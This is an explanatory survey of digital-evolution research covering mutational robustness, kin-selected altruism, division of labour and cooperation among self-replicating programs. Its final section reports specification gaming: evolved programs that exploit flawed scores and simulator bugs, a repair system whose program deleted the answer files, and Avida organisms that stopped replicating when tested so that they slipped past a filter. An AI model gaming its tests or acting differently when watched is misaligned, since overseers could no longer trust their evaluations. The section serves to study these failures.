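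Wilke and Adami (2003) explain this in *Evolution of mutational robustness* with two types that replicate equally fast. One in ten mutations is harmless to type A and one in five to type B, and the rest are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 of every 100 offspring of A survive, compared with 60 of B's. If every offspring carries a mutation, B leaves twice as many surviving offspring as A. B's descendants inherit its robustness, so the difference compounds over generations.

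### Speed multiplied by survival

The same reasoning works for types that replicate at different speeds. Let w be a type's replication rate, U the average number of new mutations in each offspring's genome, and v the share of mutations that do no harm. Suppose that all other mutations are lethal. Each offspring then receives an average of U(1 − v) lethal mutations. If mutations occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that an offspring receives no lethal mutation is exp(−U(1 − v)). Multiplying this by the replication rate gives the rate at which the type produces working offspring:

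long-run growth ≈ w × exp(−U(1 − v))

The formula also assumes that offspring inherit their parent's v, that no mutation is beneficial, that the population is large enough for chance to matter little, and that a type's growth does not depend on which other types are present.

Take a fast type with w = 1.5 and v = 0.1, and a slow type with w = 1 and v = 0.6.

| Mutations per genome, U | Growth of the fast type | Growth of the slow type |
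|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The two types grow equally fast when U equals the logarithm of the ratio of their speeds, divided by the difference in v. Here that is ln 1.5 / 0.5, or about 0.81, and at any higher U the slow type outgrows the fast one.

According to Wilke and Adami, population geneticists relied for over 30 years on a 1966 result in which robustness made no difference. Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama had shown that mutation reduces a population's average fitness by a factor of exp(−U), whatever the details of the fitness landscape. But they had assumed that the fastest type had no harmless mutations. If v is zero for every type, mutation slows them all equally and the fastest always wins.

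*The biology of digital organisms* puts the mutation rate needed to observe these effects at about one per genome. The formula suggests that the advantage of robustness grows gradually with the mutation rate, without a threshold. If two types differ in v by 0.5, as in the example, then at U = 1 the more robust one can match a rival that replicates 65 per cent faster. At U = 0.225, the rate in the EQU experiment, it can match a rival that is 12 per cent faster, and at U = 0.05, a typical rate of copying errors for Tierra's ancestor, only one that is 2.5 per cent faster.

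Robustness can also increase when all the working genotypes replicate at the same speed. Suppose only three genotypes work, and single mutations connect the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The second genotype receives mutants from both of the others, which receive mutants only from it. If offspring carry at most one mutation, the second genotype settles at 41 per cent of the population rather than a third. It is also the most robust, because two of its possible mutations are harmless, compared with one for each of the others. Wilke and Adami describe the general result that a population spreading through harmless mutations concentrates where such mutations are most common.

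### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Charles Ofria, Richard Lenski and Christoph Adami published an experiment in Avida that tested whether slower replicators could outcompete faster ones. They used each of 40 different ancestors to found two populations, which evolved for 1,000 generations in identical environments. One population averaged 0.5 mutations per genome at each replication and the other averaged 2. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common one from the high-mutation population. In two of these pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

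The researchers then made the two genotypes in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, starting with equal numbers of each in a population of 3,600. The faster genotype won every competition at low rates, but at high rates the slower one drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs. The mutation rate at which the slower genotype began to win ranged from about 0.9 to 3.6 mutations per genome, and was above 1 in nine pairs.

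Wilke and his colleagues called this "survival of the flattest". On a fitness landscape, the fast genotype sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness, while the slow one sits on a lower, flatter peak, where mutants do nearly as well as their parent. The 12 pairs were a demanding test because their differences in speed were so large. They do not show how often such a large trade-off evolves, since the difference was smaller in the other 28 pairs.

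Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and found that the exact switching rates were less reliable. Avida gives each organism an arbitrary starting fitness so that they don't all begin replicating at once. The original experiment used the same starting values in every competition between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new values each time, the average switching rate in populations of 3,600 rose from 1.39 to 2.05. One pair's rate fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern. They also found no consistent effect of population size, whereas *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports a strong one. The slow genotype's advantage at high mutation rates therefore held up better than any particular switching rate, which matters for predictions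 about viruses and viroids.

These competitions started with equal numbers, but a slow, robust type would normally begin as a single mutant among faster rivals. Wilke and Adami say it can still take over. In Wilke's simulations of replicating RNA, such mutants sometimes spread through the population. Later theory showed that they can do so only if their descendants would eventually outgrow the established type. The mutant's own replication rate has only a minor influence on its chances.

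A Caltech news release described the winning genotypes as "unselfish" and suggested that selection was acting not on individuals but on groups of closely related mutants, known in evolutionary theory as quasispecies. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* instead treats robustness as a component of fitness, alongside replication speed, so the flattest genotypes can be the fittest at high mutation rates. This account is clearer because the mutants are the genotype's own descendants. A genotype whose mutants work has more descendants and gives up nothing for the benefit of others.

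However, a flat peak is not always enough to win. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes competitions between simulated replicators whose overall replication rates were similar. The steep types quickly beat the flat ones in all pairings but one, where the steep type was already close to the highest mutation rate it could survive. Parasites were much more abundant among the flat types, which may have put those types at a disadvantage. The growth formula leaves out this kind of interaction.

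### What makes a genome robust

Adding inert code does not reduce the average number of harmful mutations per offspring if every instruction has the same chance of mutating. Suppose a genome of 50 instructions receives an average of one mutation each time it is copied, and 20 per cent of mutations are harmless. Each offspring then receives an average of 0.8 harmful mutations. With another 50 inert instructions, the genome receives an average of two mutations, of which 60 per cent are harmless, so the average number of harmful mutations is still 0.8. The longer genome also takes more time to copy.

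Digital organisms become more robust even when genome length is fixed, though they usually replicate more slowly as a result. Wilke and Adami suggest that the organisms recode their programs to tolerate faults, which can involve adding redundancy or losing highly optimised functions, but acknowledge that the details are poorly understood.

More complex programs can also be more robust. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 1999) compared simple organisms, selected only for fast replication, with complex ones that had evolved to earn rewards for mathematical operations. The researchers introduced millions of single and multiple mutations and measured how each changed fitness. Single mutations did less damage, on average, to the complex organisms. The researchers had not rewarded robustness itself, so the complex organisms'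 extra robustness may have been a by-product.

The same experiment showed that mutations often interact. Two mutations that each reduce fitness to 80 per cent of its previous level should together reduce it to 64 per cent if they act independently. Lenski and colleagues found that the combined damage was usually milder than expected under independence. The growth formula assumes that mutations act independently, so it is only an approximation.

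Mutations interact less as genomes adapt to a high mutation rate. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (Edlund and Adami, 2004) followed lineages in which the average effect of a mutation fell until, in many cases, up to 30 per cent of mutations were neutral. Over the same period, the effects of multiple mutations became closer to independent. Edlund and Adami interpret this as a sign that vital parts of the program that had depended on one another became separate. In a tightly connected program, the first mutation may already have disabled whatever a second would damage, which would explain why mutations in fragile genomes do less combined damage than their separate effects would predict.

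### Robustness in small populations

In small populations, chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every organism, even when mutations are rare. This is called genetic drift. As a rough rule, selection cannot reliably remove a mutation that reduces fitness by less than one divided by the population size. That limit is 1 per cent for 100 organisms and 0.01 per cent for 10,000.

In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 organisms and 100 populations of 10,000. Each ran for 100,000 generations, with an average of 0.1 mutations per genome. Organisms could become fitter only by copying themselves faster. LaBar and Adami then took the most common genotype from each population and tested all 1,250 possible single-instruction changes to it.

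| Effect of the mutation | Median share, small populations | Median share, large populations |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 40% | 26% |
| Lowers fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Lowers fitness by 5% or more, but not lethal | 8% | 5% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

The average fitness of the mutants was almost the same in both groups, but the groups differed in their share of slightly harmful mutations, which drift can spread. To see whether this mattered, LaBar and Adami used each genotype to found ten populations of only 50 organisms and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. The genotypes from small populations lost a median of 1 per cent of their fitness, while those from large populations lost 6 per cent.

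LaBar and Adami argue that small populations evolve drift robustness, the ability to maintain fitness despite genetic drift, because they cannot stay on fitness peaks that lack it, not because robust genotypes outcompete the others. A small population can reach a peak by accumulating many small improvements, but drift soon undoes them. It can stay on a peak where most harmful mutations are severe, because selection removes those mutations. Small populations are therefore found mainly on these drift-robust peaks, even when their fitness is somewhat lower.

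Their mathematical model estimates how small a population must be for this to happen. It has two peaks, one reached by a single large improvement and the other by n small ones. The first is lower by an amount ε. Populations settle mostly on the lower peak if they are smaller than:

critical size = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / 2ε

Here κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit, and is less than 1. With κ = 0.01 and a 1 per cent difference in height between the peaks, the critical population size is about 230 organisms for two small steps and about 920 for five. If the difference in height is much larger, only very small populations settle on the lower peak.

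Low fitness alone does not explain the difference. When LaBar and Adami compared equally fit genotypes, those from small populations still had fewer possible mutations that were slightly harmful than those from large ones. In another 100 small populations, LaBar and Adami tested each mutant and blocked harmful mutations, as Covert had done. (Such tests can go wrong, since organisms in another experiment evolved to stop replicating when tested.) These populations became as fit as the large ones had been, but their genotypes had more possible mutations that were slightly harmful, and they lost 5 per cent of their fitness in the drift test. Harmful mutations had therefore kept the earlier small populations off the fragile peaks.

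Populations can even gain drift robustness when more of their mutations become lethal. In 22 of the small populations and only 4 of the large ones, a beneficial mutation halved the share of mutations that were harmful but not lethal, and in every case it also made more mutations lethal. A lethal mutation cannot spread by chance because its carrier leaves no offspring. At 0.1 mutations per genome, a genome in which a third of mutations are lethal loses only about 3 per cent of its offspring to them. At 2 mutations per genome it would lose about half, so this kind of drift robustness could ruin a small population with a high mutation rate.

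The result depends on the environment. LaBar and Adami did not reward logic tasks, because genomes that evolve to perform them already have few slightly harmful mutations.

### When mutation overwhelms selection

The growth formula predicts which type will win, but the winner may still die out. If each organism makes R copies of itself before it dies, the population can persist only if at least one copy is viable on average, so R × exp(−U(1 − v)) must be at least 1. The limit is an average of about 0.7 lethal mutations per offspring for organisms that make two copies, and about 1.6 for those that make five.

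Two of Ray's Tierra communities may have crossed this limit. Their genomes grew roughly tenfold while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, so each copy contained about ten times as many mutations. Both communities died soon after the most common genome lengths rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one, only a few replicating organisms were left at the end, and all their offspring were sterile. Ray suggested that the genomes had "melted" because none could reliably produce accurate copies.

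Selection favours whatever replicates best now, even if it later destroys the population. Sniegowski (2017) explains in a lecture that evolution can raise mutation rates far enough to do this, because harmful mutations take time to accumulate and selection does not act on harm that has not yet occurred. Longer genomes could have spread in Tierra in the same way, if their immediate advantage outweighed the early harm from extra mutations.

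Ray's explanation is plausible but unproven. At his usual rates of copying error, a genome of 1,400 instructions would get 0.6 to 1.4 mutations per copy. Even at the higher rate, a quarter of the copies would have no copying errors, which could be enough to sustain the population if each organism made several copies. But Tierra had other sources of error besides copying, so the share of working offspring was probably lower. A third community died abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate to a high level, which is more direct evidence that mutation alone can destroy a population.

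## When do digital organisms cooperate, sacrifice themselves or divide labour?

Altruism is harder to explain than robustness or the social behaviour of Tierra's organisms, neither of which involved a sacrifice, because an altruist leaves fewer offspring so that another organism can leave more. According to Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, altruism can spread when rB > C, where B is the number of extra offspring the recipient leaves, C is the number the altruist gives up, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness here means how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene for altruism.

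*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule's numerical predictions with simulated robots that lived in groups of eight and could share food. For each combination of five cost-to-benefit ratios and five levels of relatedness, 20 populations evolved for 500 generations. Sharing evolved where Hamilton's rule predicted it would. Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness, the wider theory behind the rule. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) argue that recent proposals to abandon the theory rest on misunderstandings.

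In the robot experiments, the researchers set the relatedness themselves. Researchers using Avida have studied how an organism's help comes to reach others with the same gene, and what happens when cheaters receive it too.

### Directing help to other altruists

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) added instructions to Avida that let an organism donate energy to a neighbour. The donor lost 5 units and the recipient gained 50, so under Hamilton's rule selection should favour donation when the relatedness between them is above 0.1. Each organism could make up to 100 donations. The ancestor had none of these instructions, so they could arise only by mutation. Each experiment had 50 populations of 3,600 sexually reproducing organisms. For comparison, the researchers added one instruction that donated to a random neighbour and one that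 did nothing.

Selection worked against random donations. Organisms made them less often than they executed the instruction that did nothing. This is a little surprising because offspring stay close to their parents, so neighbours are often related. A likely reason is that neighbours also compete for the same few cells, so helping one relative partly harms others.

Donations to parents and offspring, by contrast, rose almost to the limit of 100, as long as the recipient gained at least about three times what the donor lost. Hamilton's rule puts the threshold a little lower, at two, because parents and offspring share half their genes by descent.

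Organisms did even better with an instruction to donate to any neighbour whose genome differed from their own by fewer than 15 mutations, regardless of kinship. About a third of the donations to parents and offspring had gone to organisms that differed by 15 or more. When both instructions were available, each organism executed the similarity instruction about 90 times and the kinship instruction fewer than 10 times.

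In theory, the most accurate way to choose whom to help is what Richard Dawkins called a green beard, a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others that have it. Clune and colleagues wrote an instruction that donated only to neighbours that had the same instruction and executed it at least once. The software checked this by running each newborn in a separate test environment. Although recognition seemed perfect, donations based on similarity still outcompeted green-beard donations.

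The green beard worked poorly at first because an organism needed to donate only once to get this mark, which qualified it for help. An organism that donated once qualified for as much help as one that donated 50 times, so selection favoured "falsebeards", which had the mark but gave only the minimum. To test this explanation, the researchers raised the number of donations required from 1 to 25, 50 and 100. Each time, organisms evolved to give about the required number and little more. When the requirement was 100, targeting help by green beard beat targeting it by kinship or similarity.

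In the last version, organisms donated only to those that made exactly as many donations as they did. A mutant that gave less therefore lost the help of its more generous neighbours. This method also outperformed donating based on kinship or similarity, and donations stayed near the maximum for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients were an average of 53 mutations apart, compared with 14 for donations to parents and offspring. They didn't need to be close relatives, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule refers to sharing the gene for altruism.

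Clune and colleagues suggest that cheating among kin limits itself. A mutant that gives less still receives help from its closest relatives, and its offspring gradually replace those relatives. The cheaters can then get help only from one another, and more generous families displace them. This was a thought experiment, though it fits the high levels of donation that persisted.

These results show that selection favours accurate targeting when the software guarantees that accuracy. Organisms could fake a beard only by giving the minimum, and in the last version no mutation could separate the beard's colour from the organism's generosity. Clune and colleagues doubt that living organisms use such a system.

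### Deaths that help relatives

Some single-celled organisms kill themselves. Biologists have proposed that this behaviour is a malfunction, a leftover from an earlier environment, or a side effect of a useful gene. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (*Suicidal selection*, 2019) tested whether a benefit to relatives could be enough by itself for selection to favour it. They removed Avida's other rewards and let mutation introduce an instruction that had a 5 per cent chance of killing the organism that executed it. When an organism died this way, relatives within two cells had offspring that ran five times as fast. A neighbour counted as a relative if its 100-instruction genome differed from the dead organism's in no more than three places.

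After about 2,000 generations, 12.5 per cent of organisms attempted suicide, compared with 0.09 per cent in control populations where a death had no effect on the neighbours. Most attempts failed, so many carriers of the instruction survived to reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that kin selection can produce an occasional risk of suicide in populations that started without it, but not that suicide arose this way in any particular microbe.

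How often organisms attempted suicide depended on the rule for recognising relatives. When the researchers counted every organism as a relative, attempts fell to 0.05 per cent. By update 2,000, each death in those populations was helping about 18 cheaters (organisms that counted as relatives but lacked the suicide instruction), compared with about 5 under the three-difference rule. The rule could also be too strict. When only exact copies counted, an early death helped about 7 neighbours instead of 20, and 7.6 per cent of organisms attempted suicide.

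In another version, a death slowed the offspring of unrelated neighbours to a fifth of their normal speed but did not affect relatives. Some *E. coli* similarly burst and release a toxin that their relatives can resist. Selection also favoured suicide in this version of the experiment, but less strongly, and 7.1 per cent of organisms attempted it. The strictest rule worked about as well as the three-difference rule in this case, because organisms that did not count as relatives were harmed rather than denied a benefit.

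When an organism explodes to kill competitors, its death is wasted if none are nearby. Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014), in *More Bang For Your Buck*, let organisms evolve to sense how many of the surrounding cells held relatives and to explode only if the share was below some threshold. An explosion killed every unrelated organism within two cells. The threshold, which could also evolve, settled at about 92 per cent, so organisms held back only when nearly all the surrounding cells held relatives. Organisms that could sense their neighbours killed an average of 2.0 competitors per explosion, compared with 1.2 for those that could not.

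Johnson and colleagues then put hand-written versions of the two types in competition with each other. When the types started in equal numbers, the organisms that could sense relatives won all 30 contests. But they lost all 30 when they started as 5 per cent of the population, and the other type also lost every time it started at 5 per cent. Each type's explosions killed the other, so a rare type probably faced many attacks and had few relatives nearby to fill any space its own explosions cleared. A better form of altruism may therefore fail to spread if it has to start from a single mutant.

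Location mattered for the same reason in an earlier Avida experiment, which Johnson and colleagues summarise. Suicide was most likely to evolve when offspring stayed near their parents, and less likely when the software scattered them at random.

### Dividing work to save time

In the experiments on altruism, organisms reproduced individually. In Heather Goldsby's experiments on the division of labour, whole groups competed and reproduced, so an organism that did only part of the work could succeed if its group did well. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes how Michael Wade applied the same kind of selection to flour beetles, breeding from either the largest or the smallest groups. After nine rounds, the groups bred for large size averaged 178 beetles and those bred for small size averaged 20.

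In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) varied how much time an organism lost when it switched between computational tasks. Suppose two tasks each take 10 steps and every switch takes 5. In 30 steps, two organisms that alternate between the tasks complete four, whereas two specialists complete six. If switching took no time, both pairs would complete six.

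As the penalty for switching tasks rose, groups increasingly evolved to divide the work. Members coordinated by sending messages, by taking different roles in different places, and by splitting a task into parts. When the penalty was high, many organisms could no longer perform tasks without the rest of their group. Goldsby and colleagues point out that the parts also lose abilities while the whole gains them in major transitions such as the origin of multicellular life.

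### Cells that stop reproducing

Specialists in such a group may still reproduce, but most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation. According to the "dirty work" hypothesis, this is because the chemistry that powers a cell also damages its DNA. A body can avoid passing on the damage if some cells do this work while others stay inactive and keep an undamaged copy of the genome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea with a system based on Avida.

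Their world held 400 groups, each of which grew from one cell to at most 25. Cells earned resources for their group by performing Avida's nine logic functions. When a group had collected 500 units, the software chose one of its cells at random, sometimes mutated it, and used it to found a new group, which replaced an existing one. A cell could remove itself and its descendants from this draw by executing a particular instruction. Each time a cell performed any function except NOT, every instruction in its genome had a small chance of mutating.

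When the work caused no damage, few cells became non-reproducing. When each mutagenic function had a 0.00075 chance of changing any given instruction in the cell's genome, an average of 72 per cent of cells became non-reproducing across 30 runs, and these cells did 99 per cent of the mutagenic work. Each performed an average of 64 mutagenic functions, which gave any one instruction nearly a 5 per cent chance of changing. Reproductive cells performed an average of 0.6, for a chance of about 0.04 per cent. At much higher levels of damage, non-reproducing cells became less common again, because cells that did the work quickly ruined their own code.

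All the cells in a group came from one founder, so the same program had to produce both kinds of cell. To find out how, the researchers replaced individual types of instruction with neutral ones and looked for a drop in performance. In 29 of the 30 runs, cells used messages from their neighbours to determine their roles. In 12, they used their position in the group, and some lineages used both.

Cells evolved to divide the work before any of them gave up reproduction. In every run, some cells first took on most of the mutagenic work while still able to reproduce, which protected the others from damage. Later mutations stopped the cells doing most of this work from reproducing. A control experiment supports this account. Whenever a reproductive cell performed a function, the researchers moved the resulting damage to whichever reproductive cell had the least damage so far, so that no cell could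 avoid damage by leaving the work to others. Under this rule, only 6 per cent of cells stopped reproducing.

The groups also did damaging work only when they benefited from it. When the harmless function NOT earned unlimited resources, groups evolved neither the mutagenic functions nor many non-reproducing cells. In another environment, where some functions caused much more damage than others, non-reproducing cells evolved in 27 of 30 runs, and groups in 24 of those 27 performed the most damaging function. When no cell could become non-reproducing, groups performed that function in only 3 of 30 runs. Groups with non-reproducing cells were more productive but aged faster. Late in life, they collected resources at 18 per cent of their early rate, compared with 40 per cent for groups that could not evolve such cells.

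A cheater in this system is a cell that does work that damages its genome but remains eligible to found new groups. Goldsby and colleagues created cheaters by disabling the instruction that makes a cell ineligible. The cheaters spread at first because they were more likely than their neighbours to found new groups, but those groups inherited the damage, and the cheaters eventually died out. Founding every group from a single cell helped eliminate them because it made the members of a group almost identical, so a cheater's descendants soon had only one another to exploit.

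The researchers built this life cycle into the software, along with the rule that groups reproduce. The experiment therefore explains how cells might give up reproduction once groups compete as units, but not how groups become such units.

### Theft among random programs

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no built-in groups or recognition of relatives. The system started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code, which can evolve self-replication from scratch. In each round, the computer joined programs in pairs and ran both at once, each with its own processor. Every instruction used one unit of energy, and the program with more energy was more likely to execute the next instruction. Programs could carry over up to 255 units of unused energy to the next round.

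The researchers added an instruction, STEAL, that let a program take energy from its partner at 80 per cent efficiency. If a program stole 16 units, its partner lost 16 but the thief gained 12.8. Each program received 24 units per round, and the shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand needed 11 to copy itself. The table gives a program's change in energy over one round if it copies itself and steals at most once.

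| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the standard models predict that stealing will take over if partners meet at random and can't remember one another. Yet the programs evolved to steal very little, even in a well-mixed population.

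Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal its partner's energy, and the word means little more than that here. These cooperative programs evolved to leave a partner's energy alone but still reproduce by overwriting its code, so the most successful of them destroy whatever they meet.

Their main explanation is that thieves can starve before they finish copying. Suppose a thief steals every time it copies a byte, and needs 11 such steps. With thefts of size d, each step uses up 1 + 0.2d units of the pair's energy, and the two programs have 48 units between them if neither has any savings. The thief therefore runs out of energy if:

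11 × (1 + 0.2d) > 48

The thief cannot finish when d, the number of units per theft, is above about 16.8. When d is 16, it needs 46.2 units and can just finish, but when d is 32 it needs 81.4. Programs that do not steal gain 13 units in a good round and can build up large reserves, which let them run faster than a poorer partner. In one recorded encounter, such a program overwrote a thief's STEAL instruction while the thief was still running.

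Theft stayed rare even without mutation. The researchers seeded random soups with a few working replicators and a few STEAL instructions, then switched mutation off. Thieves spread but stayed below 20 per cent of the population. There was much less stealing when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the starvation argument predicts.

A wider set of runs fits that argument less well. Jha and colleagues shortened STEAL to one byte, to make it easier to evolve, and varied both the efficiency and the size of thefts. Thieves made up about 20 per cent of the population on average, whether they kept 25 or 95 per cent of what they took. Their share was 31 per cent with thefts of 16 units and 8 per cent with 24, but it went back up to 30 per cent with 64, which starvation alone can't explain.

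The researchers therefore studied the order of events in a simpler model, in which agents either cooperated or defected and the one with more energy was more likely to overwrite the other. If the agents' energy after the game decided who copied whom, defectors took over. If their energy before the game decided it, cooperators took over, because the energy gained by defecting came too late to affect copying in that round. When the timing could also evolve, cooperation won unless two defectors both gained energy from meeting, and even then many cooperators survived. The model shows that timing can reverse the outcome, but it does not show that this happened in the Z80 soup.

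Relatedness may be a further reason, given Hamilton's rule. Jha and colleagues describe their result as cooperation without assortment, meaning that cooperators were no more likely than chance to be paired together. But when a program overwrites its partner, the new copy inherits whatever energy the partner had left. A thief that copies itself has therefore taken energy its offspring would have inherited. The thief gains 12.8 units and its offspring starts with 16 fewer, so together they are 3.2 units worse off. Stealing can still benefit the thief if it helps the thief finish copying first.

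Theft did spread in a later experiment with different rules. The program with more energy always ran first, and programs with more than 128 units received no free income. A rich program that was robbed could therefore become eligible for income again, so theft could increase the total energy in the soup. With thefts fixed at 16 units, a large share of the population stole. Hardly any programs stole when a random draw decided which ran first. Whether theft is suppressed thus depends on how the world distributes energy, so its suppression isn't evidence of a general tendency of self-replicating code.

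Spatial structure made little difference to theft when every program received the same energy income, but programs that met only their four nearest neighbours on a grid evolved more complex and more similar code than those in a well-mixed population. Structure mattered much more when energy income depended on location. Well-mixed populations then stayed simple and short of energy, while on the grid efficient replicators arose in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones.

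In a final set of runs, programs also solved a joint problem significantly more often when they interacted only with their neighbours than in well-mixed populations. Programs had to earn most of their energy by adding numbers. They could work alone, adding a constant to their own input, or solve the joint problem, adding their partner's input to their own. The rewards again formed a prisoner's dilemma. Two programs that solved the joint problem received 144 units each, and two that worked alone received 120 each. If only one worked alone, it received 168 and its partner 48. Programs evolved to favour the joint problem even in well-mixed populations. They solved it much less often when they had to evolve their own way of passing the inputs to each other.

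## How do evolving programs exploit the tests and worlds they are given?

Selection favours whatever a world's rules reward, and researchers sometimes discover that they have rewarded something they did not want. A program may score highly without doing what the test's designer intended, or it may exploit an error in the simulation. For years, researchers told one another such stories but usually fixed the problem and left it out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They released the collection in 2018 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

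They sorted the anecdotes into four groups:

- fitness functions that reward something other than what their authors wanted
- programs that exploit bugs in software or hardware
- legitimate solutions that go beyond what the researchers expected
- resemblances to living things, such as Tierra's parasites

Whether a behaviour counts as a loophole or a legitimate solution can depend on what the researcher wanted. One team evolved gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, looking for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but evolution produced a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution, but it would have been a loophole if the team had needed the robot to stay upright.

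### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to move across land, he scored each creature on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring, so that a tall body no longer helped.

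Replacing a flawed score can introduce a new loophole. The researcher Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures on how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some scored almost ten times as high as before. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole up into the air.

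GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the scoring software compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and the software then gave that program and all its competitors perfect scores. The deletion gave the program no advantage, but it ended selection for working programs.

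Lehman and colleagues point out that a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended solution. A creature can fall faster just by growing taller, whereas walking requires a suitable body and a way of controlling it. Similarly, many more small changes can make a program return nothing than can repair its sorting.

### Energy from errors in simulated physics

Sometimes the score is reasonable, but evolution exploits a flaw in the simulated world. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, his simulator calculated movement in short time steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when motion was fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

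Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. During a longer step, a robot's lowest cells could sink further into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping at the ground and change how the simulator calculated its steps.

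Programs can exploit the rules of a world even without a written score. The Tierra organism 72etq, for example, doubled its CPU time by obtaining twice as much memory as it needed.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria encountered a subtler problem while studying how Avida's organisms evolve at high mutation rates. He wanted to study mutational robustness separately from the benefits of performing rewarded tasks, so he tried to prevent any increase in replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the software paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. The software removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population.

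Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave organisms the same input numbers every time, and that they had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop replicating. The test therefore did not detect that they had become faster. In the main world, where the inputs varied, they performed tasks and replicated faster than before.

Ofria had told the story earlier to the magazine Discover (2005). In that version, which is otherwise the same, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they detected the test. Either response would have let them survive the test, because it removed only mutants that were faster than their parents. A mutant that performed no new task would look no faster, and one that did not replicate would look slower. If Ofria had also removed mutants that did not replicate, he would still have missed those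 that replicated but stopped processing numbers.

Both accounts describe the organisms as playing dead, but this behaviour can evolve without any intent to deceive. Suppose two mutants each gain the ability to perform a task that doubles their replication rate. The first performs it whatever the input, so the test detects the increase and the software removes the mutant. The second has faulty code that works only if a certain bit of the input is 1, and in the test that bit happens to be 0. This mutant passes the test, and its descendants spread. Later mutations that make the code work on more inputs can also spread, as long as it still fails on the test's inputs. Removing every mutant that performs the task during the test is therefore enough to produce organisms that seem to recognise the test and hide their ability.

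The Z80 programs that halted early only during a test, in the experiments by Cicala and colleagues, are a similar case.

### Why it paid to perform a task half the time

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main world. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform tasks only some of the time. The faulty mutant in the example would now perform its task about half the time, both in tests and in the main world.

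Consider a task that doubles an organism's speed, as the simplest tasks did in the EQU experiment by Lenski and colleagues. A mutant that always performs the task never passes the test. A mutant that performs it half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, its line replicates at twice the original rate half the time and at the original rate otherwise, an average of 1.5 times the original rate. The software tests only offspring with new mutations. If a fifth of offspring have one, and half of those fail, 90 per cent of all offspring survive:

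growth relative to the original type = 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35

The line therefore grows by 35 per cent per generation relative to the original type. (This ignores the time the task takes and assumes that the software always compares mutants with the original rate.)

At high mutation rates, the software tests more of the offspring. If every offspring has a mutation, half of them fail and relative growth falls to 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so the line shrinks. A larger reward can make up for the lost offspring. EQU made organisms 32 times as fast, so a line that performed it half the time would average 16.5 times the original rate. Even if it lost half its offspring, it would grow 8.25 times as fast as the original type.

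Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer benefit from behaving differently in a test, because the software now measured the same replication that selection acted on.

### How common are such exploits?

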